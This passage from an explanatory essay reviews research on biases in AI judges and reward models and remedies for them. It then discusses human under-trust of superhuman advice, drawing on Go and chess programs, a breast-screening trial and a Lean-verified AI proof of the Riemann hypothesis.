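Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training makes models favour predictable stories more when judging. They asked models from two families, at each stage of training, which of two stories was better. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story rose by as much as one percentage point over its base model's. Because the study was small, the true increase could be up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

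That result concerns the change caused by training, so the judges may already have had a preference before it. The base model in one family slightly favoured predictable stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, which found that AI judges scored text they found easy to predict higher than humans did. A 2026 study by Tutone and colleagues found that an AI judge preferred typical AI style to less predictable human stories.

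Training had clearer effects on other habits, making judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which they saw the pair. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked one trained judge which text was "more creative", it chose a story's words in random order over the story itself 87% of the time. All the judges passed this test when asked which text was "better". A judge asked to reward creativity may therefore reward nonsense instead of useful new ideas.

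Reward models sometimes favour wording that people find off-putting. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and tried to keep everything else the same. They compared the preferences of reward models and AI judges with the majority view of three people. Across all features, the models disagreed with people in 39.4% of comparisons. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed more than half the time, usually because they liked these features more than people did.

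The reward models' preference for jargon may have come from a slight pattern in their training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, people had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. They may have chosen it for other reasons, since experts may use more technical terms and also give better answers. But a reward model that learns the pattern can apply it too widely, so it may give a high score to an answer full of unfamiliar terms that many readers would distrust.

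*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) examined mistakes by AI judges and identified a "familiar knowledge bias", in which a judge prefers a response containing common knowledge to one that does what the user asked. For example, if a user wants "too many cooks spoil the broth" rewritten to praise large teams, a judge with this bias might prefer a response that repeats the original proverb.

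These cases come closer than the HelpSteer pairs to showing that judges can prefer a familiar error to an unusual correct answer, though the judges here are AI models, not people. But Park and colleagues chose cases that exposed the judges' weaknesses, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Remedies

The best evidence supports giving rejected answers another check. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to re-examine only the answers that the automatic checker had marked wrong. They then used the checker with and without TinyV to train two other models:

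| Test | First model, without TinyV | First model, with TinyV | Second model, without TinyV | Second model, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems whose answers are hard to check | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad problems | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

The gains are large only where answers are hard to check, and two of the eight scores fell slightly. Xu and colleagues also chose training problems on which the checker was known to reject correct answers, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary problems. TinyV increased computation by only about 6%. Because it can overturn rejections but not acceptances, developers should also measure how many wrong answers it accepts.

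Adding counterexamples to the training data has helped reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs that taught reward models to reject needless jargon, vagueness and similar features. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their performance on a general test stayed about the same. Park and colleagues trained a judge on 8,504 extra pairs in which the bad response was appealing but contained a serious error. In their main comparison, this judge did better in every category than one trained without those pairs.

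Developers could use the same approach for unfamiliar methods by pairing correct but unusual solutions with conventional solutions that contain an error. They would also need pairs in which the conventional solution is correct and the unusual one is wrong, or the reward model might learn to score unusual solutions higher regardless of correctness. The idea is promising, but neither study tested it.

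Developers can also correct for a judge's known errors. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases. Ordinary RLHF never produced the best behaviour, but a version that accounted for the judge's beliefs did in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, and the method had exact information about the judge's beliefs, which developers would not have in practice.

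A simpler correction would work in the two-method example. With H and F again for the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts:

true accuracy = (share accepted − F) ÷ (H − F)

For the unfamiliar method, the corrected score is (0.52 − 0.20) ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.80. For the familiar one, it is (0.74 − 0.50) ÷ (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60, so the better method now receives the higher score. To use this correction, developers need a sample of each kind of answer that they have independently checked for correctness. They would have to keep collecting new samples, because training can change which mistakes the system makes and how easily the judge notices them.

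Other remedies make unusual answers more common without changing how judges treat them. Zhang and colleagues ask a trained model for five responses and the probability of each, instead of one response. In creative writing, this made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, and factual accuracy did not fall in separate tests. The method could help a user who wants to see an unusual solution, but the user or reward model may still reject that solution.

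Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that models can regain variety by imitating enough human examples. They trained four models on people's solutions to programming problems. Before training, some produced solutions that were too similar and others produced solutions that were too varied, but all four moved closer to the human level of variety. The same approach would preserve unusual methods only if the examples included them. Skobelev and colleagues also point out that collecting more preference data does not remove raters' bias towards typical text, because a reward model that learned those preferences perfectly would learn the bias too.

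Removing unreliable raters would not solve this problem either, because a rater who dislikes every unusual answer is consistent and would pass a test that only repeats the same question. Careless or unstable ratings do seem able to have a large effect on training. In two datasets, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority view of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

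Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest checking whether people give the same rating when only the wording changes. This could reveal raters who consistently penalise odd wording.

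## Acting on advice from systems better than any human

Developers can correct for a biased judge only if someone can establish which answers are right. That is harder when a system outperforms every human at a task, as programs already do at chess and Go.

In such a task, a person's own opinion is weak evidence against the system's. Suppose a program finds the best move in 95% of chess positions and a strong player finds it in 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree and one of them is right, it is the program about 93% of the time. The player can respond to the program's move in three ways:

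- Accepting it means believing that it is the best move.
- Acting on it means playing it.
- Understanding it means knowing why it works, well enough to find a similar move in another game.

A person can follow a program's advice without believing it is correct, or believe it and still not follow it. A beginner can copy a program's move without knowing whether it is good. A strong player can believe a move is best but avoid it because the game that follows would be too complicated.

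Refusing to believe or use an answer because one doesn't understand it can be under-trust, if one has other good evidence that the answer is right. Failing to understand the answer is not under-trust in itself.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Players rate strength in Go on the Elo scale, which converts the gap between two ratings into an expected result:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

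According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has reached a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. With a gap of 1,285 points, the best human would win about one game in 1,600. This figure is uncertain because a rating that high comes from games between programs.

At least one top player quickly accepted that the programs were better. Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that computers had shown "humans are completely wrong" about the game. But a player can accept this without knowing what to play instead.

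Go players' games are evidence that people have acted on advice from programs stronger than any human. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves had long been getting closer to the program's, but agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available.

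The moves also got better. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions changed little until early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

Shin and colleagues used military service as a natural experiment. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

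In a 2023 study, Shin and colleagues found that players' decisions became more novel after the programs arrived, and that greater novelty was associated with better decisions. Professionals therefore seem to have adopted many ideas they would once have thought strange. But the researchers did not record which suggestions each player had seen and declined, so the study cannot show how often players rejected good ones.

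Better moves don't prove understanding either, because a player can memorise a program's opening and play it well without knowing why it works. Novel moves suggest that the player did more than copy old games, but the player may have prepared those with a program too.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Asking people to apply a program's idea in a new position tests their understanding more directly. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

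AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that tries out possible continuations. Inside the network, each position becomes a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked in these lists for ideas that humans might not know:

1. They collected positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the positions would be difficult.
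2. In each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered. They looked for a "concept vector", a set of weights that scores the chosen continuation higher at every step.
3. They tried to teach each concept to a weaker version of AlphaZero by showing it examples. They kept a concept only if it helped the weaker version find AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts.
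4. They checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining concept more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. Dropping those that failed removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts survived.
5. They turned the survivors into chess puzzles.

In the second step, let z⁺ and z⁻ be the network's numbers for the chosen continuation and a worse one. The method looks for the weights v with the smallest total size that satisfy:

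v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here v · z means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. If the two lists were (2, 5, 1) and (2, 3, 4), the weights (0, 1, 0) would give scores of 5 and 3. Keeping the total size small makes most weights zero, so that each concept depends on only a few features. (Weights of zero throughout would also satisfy the rule as written, so the search has to exclude them.)

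Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The number of puzzles each player saw implies the counts in brackets:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
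|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. No comparison group solved both sets without studying AlphaZero's calculations, so the second set may simply have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only that AlphaZero often plays surprising moves, and looked for those. The later version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the human study as preliminary.

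The players' comments suggest they could accept an idea that went against their habits. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move before retreating, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square it would retreat to, but afterwards called AlphaZero's version "clever". In another puzzle, the same player described AlphaZero's plan to advance a pawn in front of its own king as "not natural", but praised the move that prepared it. This player found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles on this concept, and two of the four afterwards.

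Schut and colleagues concluded that one grandmaster had not learned one of the concepts, which involved gaining space and active pieces while a pawn down. In one of the first puzzles on this concept, the player found AlphaZero's move but missed part of the plan behind it. In a later puzzle, the player considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra pawn. AlphaZero's calculations showed that the rook would be badly placed there. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may need more examples.

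The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the later puzzles but chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players preferred more familiar strategies. Nobody had told them which move AlphaZero preferred, so they were rejecting their own idea rather than advice, although this looks like under-trust of an unfamiliar move. To measure under-trust, an experimenter would have to show them AlphaZero's move without its calculations and count how often they declined to play it.

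### The best move or only a warning

INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment that came closer to giving advice during play. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked the moment as critical. In the rest, they had no help.

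Players who saw the best move made better decisions at that moment, but made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Players who received only a warning improved less at the critical moment, but also played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. For expert players, the warning provided more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the move, while weaker players gained less from it.

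The researchers think being given the answer interrupted players' thinking and made them put in less effort. One participant admitted becoming lazy and trusting the moves without calculating. Another possible cause is that the best move led to positions the players did not understand. Either way, the players acted on good advice without the understanding they needed for the next move.

A player can therefore sensibly decline a move they believe is the best one. Suppose a program's move gives a 60% chance of winning if the program also plays the rest of the game, but only 45% if the human does. If a simpler move gives the human 50%, the human should play the simpler move. Rejecting the program's move would be under-trust only if the player underestimated how well they could follow it up. In this experiment, though, seeing the best move helped players on average.

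INSEAD Knowledge does not report what share of the best moves players declined, or whether they declined surprising ones more often. The participant's remark about laziness suggests that some players trusted the advice too much.

### Why trust is easier to earn in games

Someone who knows only the rules of a game can tell from the results which player is stronger, without understanding the moves. AlphaGo Zero, for example, won 89 games to 11 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie. If the two programs were equally strong, a score that lopsided would occur far less than once in a trillion 100-game matches.

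A score is evidence about a player's moves in general, not about any particular one. To test a single move, people can replay the game from the same position. If the move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, about 200 games would usually be enough to show it, and a program can play them all without a human present. The result depends on who plays, since a move that works for two programs may not work for two people.

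These tests also let people discover that they have rejected a good move. A player who dislikes a program's suggestion can play their own move against the program and see how the game goes.

People can doubt where a move came from even when it gets a good result. Kasparov was so surprised by Deep Blue's play in their 1997 match that he accused IBM, its maker, of cheating. He maintained the charge for nearly 20 years, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. The accusation made sense only if the moves seemed too good for a machine, so he was not rejecting them as bad.

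### Medicine without a replay

Doctors cannot treat the same patient twice to compare two decisions, and the results of a decision may take years to appear. This makes it harder for them to notice when they have rejected correct advice.

The Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier illustrates the problem. For every 1,000 mammograms that only the AI system had flagged, the panel called back about 46 women and found about 10 cancers. It dismissed the other 954 warnings without finding out at once how many were correct:

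| Cancer among the dismissed warnings | Cancers missed | Share of correct AI warnings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1 | About 9% |
| 1% | About 10 | Almost half |

Both percentages in the first column are invented. A panel that saw results only for the women it called back could not tell which was closer to the truth, so it would not know whether it was using the AI's warnings well or ignoring many correct ones.

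The trial is only a partial guide to advice from superhuman systems, because it does not establish that the AI was better than every radiologist. It also sorted warnings by who raised them, not by how unusual the marked signs looked, so the panel's scepticism could have come from unfamiliar signs, distrust of the AI, or the large number of false alarms.

### A proof in 17 million lines

In mathematics, a computer can confirm a proof written in Lean even if no human can follow the whole argument. The hardest test so far of whether people will accept such a proof came in November 2026, with the Riemann hypothesis.

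The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that it implies the prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution, even though they seem to appear at random. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying human-readable paper.

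The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they ruled out four possible faults:

| Possible fault | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The Lean statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
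| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| The code proves a different statement | Two independent tools found that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly |
| The checking program has a flaw that lets a false proof through | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

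Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's own checker accepted every file, and a second checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems depend on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the second checker went through the full proof in less than 28 minutes at MIT on the day of the proof's release.

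On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version that proves exactly the same statements in about 76,000 lines, making it more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein's checks of it finished the next day, and six checkers accepted it.

The argument therefore did not need to be as long as the first version. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge had said a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, but later called this figure a joke. The true figure was about 60,000.

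A mathematician who doubts the theorem has to read its short statement and decide whether several independent programs could all have the same fault, but doesn't have to read either version of the proof. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the test, just as they could replay a chess position.

Anyone who judged by familiarity would have chosen a rival to Alpöge's proof that was readable but much less reliable. On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that several people using AI models had reported problems in it within about eight hours. About ninety people and their AI agents then translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. According to McBurnett (2026),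 in *After the heroes*, they also showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

### Whether a proof must be understood

Many mathematicians were unhappy with Alpöge's proof, but mostly not because they doubted the theorem. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) had explained this dissatisfaction two months earlier in *After Math*, after OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They distinguish two ideas of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, share and use to make further progress.

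Their argument has three steps:

1. Mathematicians want to know what makes a statement true, not only that it is true.
2. In the past, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first grasping the main ideas, so a logical proof usually came with an intelligible one.
3. AI can produce one without the other, so a certified proof that nobody understands answers a problem but does not solve it.

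By the same standard, they don't count an inspiring argument with gaps as a genuine proof either, because it may fail to establish its conclusion. Such an argument can also hold up a field for years.

After the Riemann proof appeared, De Toffoli and Duede added in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof lets people check a result for themselves instead of taking someone's word for it. This is a weaker objection to Alpöge's proof, because anyone can run the checkers and few people could verify the longest human proofs themselves. But running a checker still means trusting software, and it gives the user no reason for the result except that the proof passed.

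The mathematician Terence Tao reached a similar position before the Riemann proof. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he describes five stages of work on a problem: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI speeds up the first two most, so proofs may accumulate faster than people can understand them. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining, refereeing and reorganising results.

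Tao proposes that a result should not be published unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human could explain it, even if it had been formally verified. He also warns that better writing by AI might not solve the problem. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Polished AI text can make hard steps look as easy as routine ones, so people may read it smoothly and learn little.

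The opposing view is that a certified result is good enough to use. Yates points out that hundreds of existing results depend on the Riemann hypothesis. Now that the hypothesis is known to be true, all their conclusions hold, whether or not anyone understands why it is true. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) similarly describes proof as the way mathematicians validate discoveries, and says that AI proofs of statements humans have failed to prove are welcome. But it adds that some proofs are more valuable because they reveal more.

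About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Alpöge's Lean code meets this standard. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) compares the definition of a proof with that of a program. People readily use a neural network that recognises cats, although nobody can explain exactly how it does so. The comparison is imperfect because the network may misclassify the next picture, while a valid proof covers every case in its statement.

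The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different uses in mind. Someone who only needs the conclusion can rely on the certificate, but someone who wants to adapt the method to a new problem needs to know how it works, or needs an AI system that does. McBurnett reports that within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis, although the extension still assumed three published theorems. This suggests that a method can be useful before mathematicians in general understand it.

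### Whether anyone under-trusts the proof

AI proofs can differ measurably from human ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each one cited. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge on propositions with more complex proofs. The study didn't measure people's reactions, so it doesn't show that readers reject unfamiliar proofs.

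De Toffoli and Duede do not seem to under-trust AI proofs in the sense relevant here. In *After Math*, they say that a Lean proof secures certainty, and their complaint is about what else a proof should provide. A reader who saw only the scare quotes in the title of their later article might conclude that the Riemann hypothesis is still open, which would be a false rejection.

Tao's rule is not under-trust either, as long as it applies only to what journals publish and what mathematicians get credit for. It would become under-trust if people also refused to rely on a certified theorem until someone could give a talk on it. Suppose a number theorist has compared the formal statement with the usual one and thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all the checks have missed an error. Refusing to use the theorem is then reasonable only if relying on a false one would do at least 9,999 times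 as much harm as relying on a true one would do good. That is hard to imagine in pure mathematics, but caution also does little harm there, because the number theorist can keep writing "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" at the start of each result.

Nobody appears to have counted how many mathematicians do this. The published reactions come from people who chose to comment, many of whom know Lean well, so they may be more willing than most mathematicians to accept the proof. Even so, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) treats the lack of a readable argument as a problem of digesting the proof, and expects that having a human author to consult will help.

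Over-trust may be the greater danger as people try to explain the proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written proof published with it, so the Lean certificate did not guarantee the written argument. The same caution applies to Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide openly relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove, and the checks on Alpöge's code do not certify its explanations.
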